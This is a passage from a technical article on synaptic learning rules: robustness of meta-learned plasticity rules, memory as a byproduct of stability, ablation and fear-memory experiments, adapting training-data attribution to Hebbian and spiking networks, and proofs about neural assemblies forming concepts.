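| According to a sum of five terms, one involving reward | 1 | 71.9% | 71.9% |

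The simplest formula leaves out both the receiving neuron and the reward, so it is neither Hebbian nor a three-factor rule. Yet its best version scored only 1.6 points below the five-term rule, a difference that is hard to detect with 200 test trials per task. A tester couldn't tell from the accuracy alone whether the network had used the reward.

The simple formula was common in the final 70, but this is weak evidence that real brains use it, because the algorithm rewarded simplicity. It is also unclear how much the networks learned in their 100 trials. Adam, the gradient method, needed nearly 5,000 times as many samples to reach similar accuracy, but Ye and colleagues point out that evolution had already built information about the tasks into the rules.

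### Rules that agree on a test can differ outside it

Confavreux and colleagues took 10,000 sets of rules that had passed a two-minute test from each of their two searches and extended the simulations to 20 minutes. Only about 25% of the sets based on the STDP formula and about 35% of those based on small neural networks still met every requirement. Most failures among the STDP sets came from the inhibitory connections, whose average weights moved outside the permitted range. The two-minute test therefore could not identify which sets would still meet the requirements after 20 minutes.

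Changing the network disrupted the rules less than running the simulations for longer. The rules generally still worked with different network sizes, connection densities and starting weights, although a few measurements sometimes fell outside their limits. Rules that survived for 20 minutes might still fail later, and Confavreux and colleagues say that they cannot prove long-term stability by simulation.

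Huehne (2025), in *Systematic analysis of meta-learned synaptic plasticity rules reveals degeneracy and fragility*, used the same search method to compare the patterns of connections that different rules produce. Distinct rules often produced very similar patterns, but some nearly identical rules produced drastically different ones. An engineer who rounds a tested rule's parameters to fit on a chip therefore can't assume that the rounded rule will produce the same pattern of connections.

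The rules differed most strikingly in an ability that the researchers had not selected for. In *Memory by a thousand rules*, Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues (2025) selected only for network stability and found thousands of sets of four rules that achieved it. Simple forms of memory were almost unavoidable byproducts, including novelty detection, in which a network responds differently to new and familiar stimuli. More complex abilities, such as replaying earlier activity, came from a further search for rules that produced them.

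In *Memory as a byproduct of stability through hysteresis*, Confavreux (2025) reports that the "vast majority" of stabilising rules also formed memories. These lasted from seconds to hours, depending on the rule, so two rules could pass the same stability test but differ in how long their networks retain memories. *Memory by accident* extends the result beyond spiking networks, finding simple memory with almost all the stabilising rules across several kinds of network. The effect was stronger in larger networks and in those with more rules active at once.

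This is due to hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its past as well as its current input. Many different sets of weights can keep a network stable, and earlier inputs affect which set it reaches.

A neuron with two inputs can illustrate this. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a stabilising rule changes each weight in proportion to its input times (1 − output), so learning stops when the output is 1. Both weights start at 1.5. Stimulus A activates only the first input, at a strength of 1, so the output is 1.5 and the rule lowers w₁ to 1. Background activity then drives both inputs at a strength of 0.5, so the output is 1.25 and the rule lowers both weights by 0.25, leaving w₁ at 0.75 and w₂ at 1.25.

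With this background input the output is exactly 1, and the neuron is stable. But if we switch learning off and present the stimuli again, A gives an output of 0.75, and stimulus B, which activates only the second input, gives 1.25. The neuron responds less to the familiar stimulus. If B had come first, the weights would have ended at 1.25 and 0.75, and the responses would be reversed. Both versions pass a stability test with background input.

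Confavreux reports that in simple linear networks, a stabilising rule that minimised the total change in the weights would leave no such trace. In the example, the smallest change that makes the neuron stable under background input reduces both weights from 1.5 to 1. At those weights, A and B produce the same response.

For neuroscientists, this suggests that simple memory needs no specially designed rule. It may be less welcome to engineers, because a device certified only as stable could respond to the same input differently depending on what it received before. Checking the device only for the desired abilities would not reveal this, so the tester would have to give copies of it different input histories and compare their responses.

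### Switching off one rule at a time

Harrington, Confavreux and colleagues (2024), in *Knocking out co-active plasticity rules in neural networks reveals synapse type-specific contributions*, used ablation to study what each of the four rules contributes when they act together. They showed each network one stimulus several times, waited, and then showed it again along with new stimuli. They measured memory as the difference in average firing between the familiar stimulus and the new ones. They then repeated the task with either one or three of the four rules switched off.

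Switching off a rule is a more precise ablation than removing the connections it acts on, because the connections still carry signals and any effect comes from their weights no longer changing. Dong and colleagues removed the inhibition itself from their digit classifier, so the effect could have come from the loss of its signals.

Switching off learning in the connections from inhibitory to excitatory neurons made more than a third of the simulations lose their normal irregular firing. Without learning between excitatory neurons, the networks usually kept the memory, but their firing rates in response to both new and familiar stimuli became highly variable. Hebbian changes between excitatory neurons therefore seem to make the responses more consistent, but the other three rules can often preserve the memory without them.

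Ablation is harder to interpret when rules can compensate for one another. If a memory survives the removal of one rule, that rule is not necessary for the memory, but it may still contribute much to it in the intact network. If removing a rule makes the network unstable, a poor memory score is weak evidence about memory, because the network is no longer working normally when it receives the familiar and new stimuli.

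Switching off three rules tests whether the remaining one is sufficient by itself. *Memory by a thousand rules* reports that most rules were unstable in isolation, even though the sets they came from were stable. Testing each rule separately would therefore reject many that work well together. A tester needs to evaluate the whole set, and to test it again if any rule in it changes.

### Weakening and restoring a fear memory

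In an animal, researchers can't simply switch off a learning rule in one type of synapse without affecting anything else. But they can change the strength of chosen synapses after learning and observe the effect on behaviour, as Nabavi and colleagues did in rats in 2014.

Fear conditioning normally pairs a tone with an electric shock until the animal fears the tone. Nabavi and colleagues replaced the tone with direct stimulation of the nerve fibres that carry sound information to the amygdala, a brain area involved in fear. The review *Neural ensembles* describes how they made these fibres sensitive to light so that flashes could activate them. After the researchers paired the flashes with shocks, the rats feared the stimulation.

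The researchers then used the same light to change the synapses. According to *Kinase and Phosphatase Engagement Is Dissociated Between Memory Formation and Extinction*, another review, low-frequency stimulation produced long-term depression, a lasting weakening of the synapses, and the fear memory became inactive. High-frequency stimulation then produced long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening, and the memory returned.

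Weakening synapses in the amygdala made the learned fear disappear, which is much better evidence of cause than a correlation. If these synapses are stronger in animals that have learned to fear a tone, they might cause the fear, or the shocks might have strengthened them while the memory formed somewhere else. If the memory had formed somewhere else, weakening the synapses should have left the fear intact.

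If weakening the synapses were the only evidence, the procedure could have injured the animal or erased the memory by disrupting the amygdala in general. The behaviour's return when the same synapses are strengthened makes this much less likely, since strengthening them should not undo an injury. Across the two steps, the behaviour follows the strength of the synapses in both directions.

Other explanations remain possible, such as the stimulation affecting fear in general. *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* reports a later experiment in mice that included controls for this. Weakening the chosen synapses a day after training greatly reduced how much the mice froze when they heard a tone, and the effect lasted up to 14 days. The mice still feared the place where they had been shocked, so the treatment had not simply made them less fearful. The same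 stimulation also left recall intact in conditioned control animals. Strengthening the synapses again brought the memory back.

*Neural ensembles* calls the 2014 experiment the "ultimate proof" that synaptic plasticity causes memory. That seems too strong if it means that synaptic strength is the only cause, and the review later discusses changes in how easily neurons fire, which may also contribute. The experiment also doesn't identify the learning rule. The researchers weakened and strengthened the synapses with artificial stimulation, and the original learning could have produced similar synaptic strengths through any of several rules.

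A tester can run a cleaner version of this experiment on an artificial network by saving the trained weights, resetting one group of connections to their values before training, and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Restoring the saved weights adds little, because it recreates the original network. A more useful control is to change the same connections by the same amount as the reset did, but in random directions. If the behaviour survives these random changes but not the reset, the tester has good evidence that it depends on what those connections learned.

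## Tracing a behaviour to training inputs without a loss function

Resetting a group of connections can show that a behaviour depends on what they learned, but not which inputs they learned it from. Suppose Diehl and Cook's classifier reads a particular 4 as a 9. An auditor who can trace the mistake to a few atypical training images can remove them or add better ones. Researchers call this kind of tracing training-data attribution. They usually define an input's influence as how differently the network would behave if it had trained on everything except that input.

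The two best-known methods for tracing a behaviour to training inputs use the training loss in their calculations, so neither applies directly to a learning rule that has none. Finding the exact step at which each method fails is useful because the rest of it may still work.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions from statistics to machine learning. They assume that training has brought the weights to the minimum of the average loss. Counting one training input slightly more heavily moves that minimum, and the effect on the loss for a test input is

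influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(training input)

The last factor, the gradient of the loss on the training input, gives the direction in which that input moves the weights. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures curvature, which determines how strongly the other inputs limit that movement. The first factor converts the weight change into a change in the test loss. The derivation requires a loss that is smooth and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum. For a simple linear classifier on MNIST, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of removing inputs and retraining.

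Without a training loss, the last two factors don't exist. An auditor can still compute the first by replacing the test loss with any smooth measure of the behaviour, such as the difference in activity between the neurons labelled 4 and those labelled 9.

Part of the method may also still apply if learning settles. At a resting point, the average update over all the inputs is zero, and counting one input more heavily moves that point. The derivatives of the average update determine how far it moves, so they can replace H. The argument doesn't require the update to be a gradient, so it should work for Oja's rule, whose weights settle. STDP is less suitable. *Constraints on Hebbian and STDP learned weights of a spiking neuron* (2020) describes the path of the weights as fundamentally a random walk, which has no exact resting point.

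### Gradient tracing

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, a method that follows the training run instead of analysing its end. In its ideal form, TracIn measures the test loss before and after every update and credits the change to the input that caused the update, so the credits add up to the total change in the loss.

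The practical form makes two substitutions. It estimates the change in the test loss as the gradient of that loss times the change in the weights, which is accurate for small steps. It then replaces the change in the weights with the learning rate η times the downhill gradient of the loss on the training input. The result is a sum over the steps that used that input:

TracIn = Σ η · ∇L(test) · ∇L(training input)

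A positive product means the step reduced the test loss. In a small MNIST network, these estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes.

Only the second substitution needs a training loss, and Garima and colleagues point out that it has to change for other update methods. For a local rule, the auditor can keep the recorded weight change and multiply it by the gradient of the behaviour. The ideal form needs no gradient, so it works with spikes too, but it requires measuring the behaviour at every step. To save computation, TracIn can use only a few saved checkpoints, which may reduce its accuracy, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods. The equivalent for a local rule would be to calculate the update that the input would cause at each checkpoint.

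Even with these repairs, TracIn counts only the change an input causes at its own training step and leaves out how that change affects later learning.

### A Hebbian neuron and two inputs

A single neuron is enough to show what this leaves out. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it learns by a plain Hebbian rule with a learning rate of 0.1:

Δw = 0.1 · y · x

The weights start at (0.5, 0.5). The first input, (1, 0), produces an output of 0.5, so the rule adds 0.05 to the first weight. The second input, (1, 1), produces an output of 1.05, so the rule adds 0.105 to both weights.

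| Training | Weights before (1, 1) | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | (0.55, 0.5) | (0.655, 0.605) |
| Without (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.6) |

The true effect of the first input is the difference between the final weights with and without it, (0.055, 0.005). The update logged for that input is only (0.05, 0). The other 0.005 in each weight comes from the second update, which was larger because the first input had made the neuron respond more strongly to the second. The first input therefore changed the second weight, although x₂ was zero in that input.

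To recover the true effect, the auditor carries the logged update forward through the second step. That step adds 0.1 · (w₁ + w₂) to each weight, which is the same as multiplying the weights by the matrix

J = [1.1, 0.1; 0.1, 1.1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying (0.05, 0) by J gives (0.055, 0.005), exactly the true effect. In a longer run, the auditor multiplies by one such matrix for every later step. The result is exact here because, for a given input, the new weights are a linear function of the old ones. For other rules, J contains the derivatives of the step, and the result is an approximation.

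Backpropagation has the same indirect effects. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) account for them by multiplying each update by a matrix J = I − ηH for every later step, where I is the identity matrix and H is the curvature of the loss at that step. Suppose our neuron instead learns by gradient descent on half the squared error, with a target output of 1 for both inputs. The first update is again (0.05, 0), but J is now [0.9, −0.1; −0.1, 0.9], and the true effect is (0.045, −0.005).

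In this example, gradient descent partly corrects the earlier change, while Hebbian learning amplifies it. If (1, 1) appeared ten times instead of once, the first input's effect on the response to (1, 1) would grow from 0.05 to about 0.31 under the Hebbian rule and shrink to about 0.005 under gradient descent. Tracing behaviour from an incomplete log can therefore be much less accurate for plain Hebbian learning than for gradient descent.

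Under learning rules that limit the weights, the effects of earlier inputs tend to fade. With the soft-bounded STDP on Podobas's chip, each pair of spikes 3 ms apart that strengthens a synapse also multiplies any earlier difference in its weight by about 0.976. After 100 such pairings, only about 9% of the difference remains, provided that the difference hasn't changed any spikes in the meantime.

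### Keeping a log of updates

Keeping a log takes the least computing time of the options, because the auditor records the updates during the original run. Its main drawback is storage. Diehl and Cook's largest network has about five million trained weights and saw 900,000 images, so recording every weight's change for every image, at four bytes each, would take about 18 terabytes. But a neuron's weights change only when it fires. If one neuron fires for each image, the log would hold only 784 numbers per image, or about 2.8 gigabytes in total.

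For some rules, we can also use a log to trace an output directly to training inputs. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, start from the fact that each gradient update to a linear layer is the product of a training input and an error signal. The layer's output is therefore the output of its starting weights plus the sum of the stored error signals, each scaled by how similar its training input is to the test input. Plain Hebbian learning fits the same formula, with the neuron's own activity in place of the error. In our example, the response to (0, 1) is 0.605. The starting weights contribute 0.5, the first input 0 and the second input 0.105.

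This explains where the weights came from but doesn't predict what would happen without a particular input. *PRUNE* (2025) describes Amnesiac Machine Learning, a method for making networks forget data that stores the updates from each batch and subtracts them on request. Subtracting the first update from our neuron would leave the weights at (0.605, 0.605), whereas training without the first input would give (0.6, 0.6). Subtraction is exact only if later updates don't depend on the weights. *A Theory of Local Learning* analyses such a case, a Hebbian rule in which the trainer fixes the output at its target value, so each update depends only on the input and the target.

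### Running the training again

Retraining without an input shows that input's true effect under any learning rule, with or without spikes, but testing each of the 60,000 MNIST training images separately would take 60,000 runs. *Attack and Reset for Unlearning* (2024) describes a system called SISA that saves time by restarting from the last state saved before the unwanted data. This would help little with Diehl and Cook's largest network, which was shown each image about 15 times, so every image first appeared near the start of the run. It is more practical to use the log to choose a few suspect images to test, or to remove whole groups, such as all the 4s in an unusual style.

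Both runs must use the same random numbers, since Diehl and Cook's input spikes come at random times. If the program draws all its random numbers from one continuous sequence, leaving out an image changes the spikes for every image after it. The auditor should therefore give each presentation of an image its own random seed. The result may still be peculiar to one network, so the auditor has to repeat the comparison with several sets of seeds and average the results to learn how an input affects networks trained this way in general.

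The repeated run also has to include the labelling stage. Diehl and Cook reuse the training images to decide which digit each neuron represents, so a mislabelled image can change the classifier's answers without affecting any weights.

If the network influences its own future inputs, as a robot's controller does, replaying the recorded inputs with one removed does not measure that input's true effect. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, studies a learner that chooses between two options and learns from the rewards. Removing one experience changes its later choices, and so what it experiences next. In one of Rege's examples, replaying the recorded data gives an effect of the opposite sign to the true one. Rege also proves that, in general, no amount of replay can recover the true effect. An auditor would need to let the altered learner interact with the environment again,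 or know exactly how its choices affect the data.

### Differentiating through the training run

We can avoid thousands of runs by treating training as a single function and differentiating the final behaviour with respect to the importance of each input. The calculation works backwards from the final weights. In our example, the response to (0, 1) has the gradient (0, 1) with respect to those weights. Multiplying by the transpose of J gives (0.1, 1.1), the gradient with respect to the weights before the second step. The dot product of this gradient with the first update, (0.05, 0), is 0.005, which is the correct effect of that update on the response. In a longer run, one backward pass gives the influence of every training input on one behaviour.

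In principle, a behaviour can be traced to training inputs without a loss function. The method in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) requires only that each training step be a differentiable function of the previous state. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that the simplest implementation would store terabytes of data even for MNIST. Their algorithm, REPLAY, keeps a few checkpoints and recomputes the states between them, so its storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

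*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) used it to predict how removing a random 1% of the training data would affect an image classifier. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. Tracing each behaviour takes three to five times as much computation as training the network once.

Researchers can already differentiate through Hebbian learning. *Learning to learn with backpropagation of Hebbian plasticity* (Miconi, 2016) derives the gradients, and *Differentiable plasticity* (2018) implements them, including a version with Oja's rule, in a few extra lines of ordinary code. *Backpropamine* (2020) adds a broadcast signal that controls learning, much like a three-factor rule. All three papers use the gradients to train the plasticity itself, but the same gradients would also work for attribution.

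This approach fails when neurons spike. Suppose the first input still adds 0.05 to the first weight, but at the second step the neuron fires only if its total input exceeds 1.02, and a spike adds 0.1 to both weights. With the first input, the total is 1.05, so the neuron fires and the weights reach (0.65, 0.6). Without it, the total is 1, so the neuron does not fire and the weights stay at (0.5, 0.5). The true effect of the first input is (0.15, 0.1), but the derivative gives only (0.05, 0) because a very small change in the weights would not have changed whether the neuron fired.

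A surrogate gradient gives a different but unreliable answer. *Robust Industrial Cyber Physical Classification Using Neuromorphic Temporal Embeddings* (2026) uses the slope k/(1 + k|U − threshold|)², where U is the neuron's potential and k is 25. For our neuron, with U as the total input, this gives an effect of about (0.091, 0.041), which is still too small. If the threshold were 1.2, the neuron would be silent in both cases and the true effect would be (0.05, 0), but the surrogate would give about (0.056, 0.006), including an indirect effect that doesn't exist. Such errors are tolerable in training, where the gradient only has to give a useful direction, but they make the surrogate unsuitable for attribution, which requires the correct value.

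Rounding causes the same problem. On Podobas's chip, where weights move in steps of 1/32, a small difference in an update either disappears or becomes a whole step.

An auditor can test for this problem beforehand. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training often gives infinite or useless gradients even without spikes, so they propose a check that takes three training runs and no differentiation. To apply it to attribution, the auditor would lower an input's importance in two equal steps and see whether the behaviour changes by similar amounts. If it doesn't, the derivative is unreliable.

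| Option | What it measures | Main cost | With spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of updates | Direct effects only | Storage for every update | Works |
| Repeated training | The true effect on fixed data | One run per input or group | Works if the random numbers match |
| Differentiation | Approximate effects of all inputs | About 3–5 training runs per behaviour | Can miss or invent effects |

### Recent work and the gap for local rules

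Most recent research on attribution tries to make the third option more accurate or reduce the computation it needs. Bae and colleagues divide training into segments and use average gradients and curvatures within each, so they need only six checkpoints. Their method requires a loss, although one could in principle average the derivatives of a local rule in the same way. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to study many behaviours by combining several in each backward pass. For 500 test images, using 100 passes instead of the full 500 lowered the rank correlation between its predictions and retraining from 0.91 to 0.45.

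*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant result for local rules. Existing methods often assume plain gradient descent even when the network was trained with the AdamW optimizer. Using the correct update rule raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 in one language model. Substituting a gradient for an STDP update would probably cause larger errors, because AdamW and gradient descent at least follow the same loss, and STDP has none. The paper also reports that errors grow with the learning rate and the number of training steps after the input. In a small image network with a high learning rate, the correlation was only 0.09 even with the correct rule.

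According to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), the same example can have a very different influence early in training than late in training. An auditor of a device that learns online should therefore ask about the influence of a particular occurrence of an input, not of the input in general.

These methods are beginning to reach practical systems. *GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to robots that learn by imitation, to estimate how each recorded demonstration affects performance. But no published study appears to apply training-data attribution to Hebbian learning, STDP or any spiking network. The nearest is probably *Efficient Training of Spiking Neural Networks by Spike-aware Data Pruning* (2025), which selects a small, informative part of the training data to save time but does not trace a behaviour back to its causes. A first experiment could be as small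 as training a 100-neuron version of Diehl and Cook's network, removing groups of images, and comparing the true effects with the estimates from a log.

### Reading the trained network

An auditor can also examine the finished network, most simply by drawing each neuron's incoming weights as a picture. This shows the neuron's receptive field, the pattern of input to which it responds most. Irie and colleagues note that the raw weights of neural networks are rarely readable, except for image filters. Diehl and Cook's digit-like weights are another exception. A neuron labelled 9 whose picture looks partly like a 4 would be a likely cause of the mistake above, and the log would list the images on which it fired. However, the picture leaves out the neuron's threshold and its competitors, and the method is much harder to use in deeper layers, whose inputs are not pixels.

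A probe is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activity, like the fresh readouts discussed earlier. It works for any learning rule, but the tester again needs an untrained network for comparison. The network also may not use the information that a probe detects. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) combines the two approaches to find which training examples mattered most to a probe's predictions. For a locally trained network, the auditor could do this by removing a group of inputs, repeating the training and fitting the probe again.

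Saliency maps show which parts of an input most affect the output, and they usually come from the gradient of the output with respect to the input. The learning rule doesn't matter, because the weights are fixed and the output can be differentiated even if training used no gradient. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a study of fraud detection, makes such maps for a spiking network. It uses a loss to compare the network's spike count with the correct class, then sends the gradient back to the input. This loss is computed to explain the output, so the same procedure could be applied to a network trained by STDP.

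In Diehl and Cook's network, a basic saliency map would add little because the input to each excitatory neuron is a weighted sum of pixel activity, so its gradient is the neuron's receptive field for every image. A more useful map would include the competition between neurons. Because that competition involves spikes, the map would need a surrogate gradient or a method without gradients. *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals* (2021) builds its maps without gradients, using the intervals between spikes. Temporal Spike Attribution, from *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (2023), combines spike times with the weights and gives a small negative score to neurons that stayed silent. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) examines groups of neurons in neighbouring layers whose activity is correlated.

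These maps can disagree, and looking plausible is weak evidence that a map is right. The auditor can test a map by erasing the pixels it marks as important and rerunning the network with the same random seed, then comparing the change in output with the change from erasing the same number of other pixels.

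## Proofs that Hebbian learning forms the intended concepts

The methods so far examine a network after it has learned, but for some simplified networks researchers can prove before any training that a Hebbian rule will produce the intended behaviour. A proof requires researchers to specify that behaviour in advance, whereas Diehl and Cook identified the digit each neuron stood for only after training. A proof also covers every input of a stated kind, including those nobody has tested. But it applies only to networks that meet its assumptions, and few real networks do.

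*Assemblies of Neurons Learn to Classify Well-Separated Distributions* (Dabagia, Papadimitriou and Vempala, 2021) proves that a simple Hebbian rule can form a separate assembly of neurons for each class of input. An assembly is a set of densely and strongly connected neurons that fire together to represent one thing, such as an object or a word.

### The model

The model has a sensory area, which receives the input, and a learning area, each with n neurons. Each sensory neuron connects to each learning neuron with probability p, and the learning neurons connect to one another with the same probability. All weights start at 1. At each time step, only the k learning neurons with the most input fire, which models inhibition. If neuron j fires and neuron i fires one step later, the weight from j to i is multiplied by 1 + β.

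Each class of input has a core of k sensory neurons. In every sample from the class, each core neuron fires independently with probability r, while the other sensory neurons fire much more rarely. During training, the learning area receives several samples of one class in a row, then rests before the next class. The learning rule uses no labels, but someone has to sort the samples by class beforehand.

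### Why the same neurons keep winning

A small example shows how the assembly forms. Let k be 2, and let sensory neurons 1 to 4 be the core. Learning neuron P receives connections from sensory neurons 1, 2 and 3, Q from 2 and 3, and R from 3, 4 and 5. Neuron 5 is outside the core but happens to fire in the second sample. We ignore connections within the learning area.

| Sample | Sensory neurons firing | Input to P | Input to Q | Input to R | Winners |
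|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | P and Q |
| Second, β = 0 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | R and either P or Q |
| Second, β = 0.1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3 | R and either P or Q |
| Second, β = 0.6 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3 | P and Q |

P and Q win the first sample because they happen to have more connections from the neurons that fired. Learning strengthens those connections, and the second sample reuses two of them. If β is large enough, this outweighs the extra input R receives by chance.

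The general proof follows the same reasoning, treating each neuron's input as approximately normally distributed and calculating how much input a newcomer needs to enter the top k. Connections from the core to a neuron that has been in the top k t times have grown by a factor of about (1 + β)^(rt), so the neuron's chance of dropping out falls rapidly as t increases.

### What the theorems guarantee

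The creation theorem gives a minimum for β. With L = 2 ln(n/k), it is

β₀ = [(√2 − r²) · √L + √6] / [r² · (√(kp) + √L)]

If β is at least β₀, then with high probability no new neurons join after a number of samples proportional to log k. The number of neurons that ever win is at most

k / (1 − exp(−(β/β₀)²))

This is about 1.58k when β is β₀ and about 1.02k when β is 2β₀. A companion theorem covers recall. When a new sample of the class arrives, all but a fraction e^(−kpr) of the neurons that fire belong to the assembly.

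The multiple-assembly theorem covers a second class, B, whose core shares a fraction α of its neurons with the core of the first class, A. The new assembly meets the same size limit, and the two assemblies share at most αk neurons. The classification theorem then says that when a new sample of B arrives, the fraction of firing neurons that belong to B's assembly is at least

1 − 2 exp(−½ (γα − 1)² kpr)

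Here γ is a lower bound on the average weight from a class's core to its assembly. Dabagia and colleagues also consider classes that a linear threshold separates, with one assembly representing the positive class. They prove that if the gap between the classes is large enough, a positive example activates at least three quarters of the assembly and a negative example activates at most a quarter.

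"With high probability" conventionally means that the probability approaches 1 as the network grows. The theorems don't give the probability for a network of a particular size, so an engineer can't use them to calculate a chip's failure rate.

### Checking the conditions against the simulations

The theorems also place conflicting requirements on γ. Recall requires strong connections from A's core to A's assembly. But if those connections are too strong, the core neurons that A shares with B will make A's assembly fire when B appears, so the multiple-assembly theorem sets a maximum. We can evaluate these formulas at r = 0.9 for the network that Dabagia and colleagues simulated and for the one they consider realistic for a brain.

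| | Simulated network | Brain-sized network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per area, n | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Assembly size, k | 100 | 10,000 |
| Connection probability, p | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| β used or intended | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Minimum β for creation | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Minimum γ for recall | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Maximum γ at 10% overlap | Below 1, so impossible | 5.4 |

Neither network meets the creation theorem's condition on β. For the simulated network, no amount of overlap satisfies both conditions on γ, because the maximum never exceeds about 1.33. For the brain-sized network, both conditions on γ can hold only if the classes share at most about 14% of their cores.

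Yet the simulated network classified two classes perfectly after five samples of each. With β at 0.1, five samples would raise the weights from the core to only about 1.5, far below the 4.2 that the recall theorem requires. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the perfect score is ordinary test evidence, which the theorems don't add to. The simulations also rescaled each neuron's incoming weights after every class, a step that the proofs for these classes leave out.

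The proof of the classification theorem has a gap as well. One step replaces the square of a sum with the sum of two squares, which is valid only if γα is at least 1. In the brain-sized network, γα can't exceed about 0.63 if the other conditions hold. Also, when γα is exactly 1, the formula's lower bound on the share of firing neurons that are correct is −100%, so it guarantees nothing. The conclusion may still be true, since less overlap should make classes easier to tell apart, but it needs a different argument.

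The assumption about classes is also hard to satisfy, because it requires core neurons to fire independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph or a handwritten digit tend to be bright together. When Dabagia and colleagues moved to MNIST, they had no theorem to rely on. In their best version, they formed one assembly in each of ten areas, gave each area examples of a single digit, and used labels to train a linear classifier on the combined activity of 10,000 neurons. This reached 96% accuracy, compared with 89% for a linear classifier on its own and 98.4% for a two-layer network trained end to end. With fewer than 8,000 features, random non-linear features did better than these assemblies, so here too an untrained control is needed to judge what learning contributed.

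*Beyond Deep Learning* (2026) uses assemblies to divide speech into segments and classify its sounds, which is further from the proven cases. The theorems would apply only if the sounds formed classes with independent, well-separated cores.

### Changing the plasticity function

The proofs depend on the multiplicative Hebbian update. Constantinides and Nassar (2021), in *Effects of Plasticity Functions on Neural Assemblies*, simulated other updates. Their simulated areas had 100,000 neurons, about 316 of which fired at a time, and they counted an assembly as settled when the same set of neurons fired twice in a row.

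With the Hebbian update, assemblies settled faster when β was larger and never settled when it was very small. This agrees with the creation theorem, which requires learning to be strong enough, but it doesn't confirm any particular value of β₀. A version of Oja's rule, in which large weights grow more slowly, took longer but produced more densely connected assemblies.

STDP was harder to test because the model has no spike times within a step, so Constantinides and Nassar approximated the order of arrival from the strengths of the connections, or chose at random which connections to strengthen and which to weaken. Assemblies formed slowly when a random half were strengthened and never formed when only 30% were. Many settings were unstable when the size of each change was inversely proportional to the time difference, as in one common description of STDP, probably because differences close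 to zero caused enormous changes.

A proof for the Hebbian update therefore doesn't automatically apply to STDP. The simulations also tested only whether an assembly forms, not whether assemblies for different classes stay separate, which a classifier needs.

### Learning concepts made of other concepts

*Learning Hierarchically-Structured Concepts* (Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn, 2019) proves a learning theorem with a more detailed specification. The concepts form a tree. For example, a human consists of a head, a body and limbs, and a head consists of eyes, a mouth and so on. Every concept above the lowest level has the same number of parts, c, and no two concepts share a part.

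The specification requires the neuron that represents a concept to fire if at least a fraction r₂ of the concept's parts are present, and to stay silent if fewer than a fraction r₁ are present. In between, either response is acceptable. The same test decides whether each part is present, down to the lowest level. With nine parts, r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.8, the neuron must fire for eight or nine parts and stay silent for four or fewer.

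The network has one layer for each level of the hierarchy above the input. It learns by Oja's rule, which brings the length of a learning neuron's weight vector to one. Weights from neurons that don't belong to the concept shrink towards zero, so for a concept with c = 9 parts, each remaining weight settles at 1/3. The firing threshold in the theorem is (r₁ + r₂) · √c / 2, or 1.95 in this example. The neuron therefore fires when eight parts are present, giving an input of 2.67, but not when only four are, giving 1.33.

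The learning theorem says that the network will recognise every concept in the hierarchy if training shows each one at least σ times, and only after showing each of its parts at least σ times. For a hierarchy with ℓ levels above the lowest,

σ = O( (1/(ηc)) · (ℓ · log c + 1/ε) + b · log c )

where η is the learning rate, ε = (r₂ − r₁)/(r₁ + r₂), and b sets how far the irrelevant weights must shrink. With the learning rate in the theorem, 1/(4c), the example above needs on the order of a hundred showings of each concept if ℓ is 2.

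This guarantee is much stronger than a test could give. A concept with nine parts, each made of nine basic parts, has 81 basic parts, which can be present or absent in about 2.4 × 10²⁴ combinations. The theorem covers all of these combinations, but not inputs that also contain a few parts from outside the hierarchy, a case Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn leave to future work.

They also prove that some network designs can't meet the specification, however they are trained. Suppose each concept has ten parts, r₁ is 0.51 and r₂ is 0.8. The network must recognise a two-level concept when eight of its parts are present with eight of their own parts each, which makes 64 basic parts. It must not recognise the concept from five complete parts and five half-complete ones, although these contain 75 basic parts. A neuron that weights every basic part equally would need a threshold of at most 64 and above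 75, which is impossible. The proof extends this to unequal weights, so a network with a single layer above the input can't satisfy the specification.

The theorem's largest concession is its assumption that whenever training shows a concept, only one neuron learns, the one with the most input in the layer that matches the concept's level. A winner-take-all circuit could find the neuron with the most input, but the network also needs a way to assign heads to one layer and humans to the next. This assignment is a form of supervision, although Oja's rule itself uses no labels. The bottom-up schedule adds more supervision, since someone has to teach heads before humans.

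A second theorem relaxes the schedule slightly by letting each showing leave out some parts at random. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of neurons in a layer, but it requires vastly more showings. In the nine-part example, with six random parts shown each time, the formula gives more than 4 × 10¹⁴ showings, before multiplying by a logarithm and an unspecified constant. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

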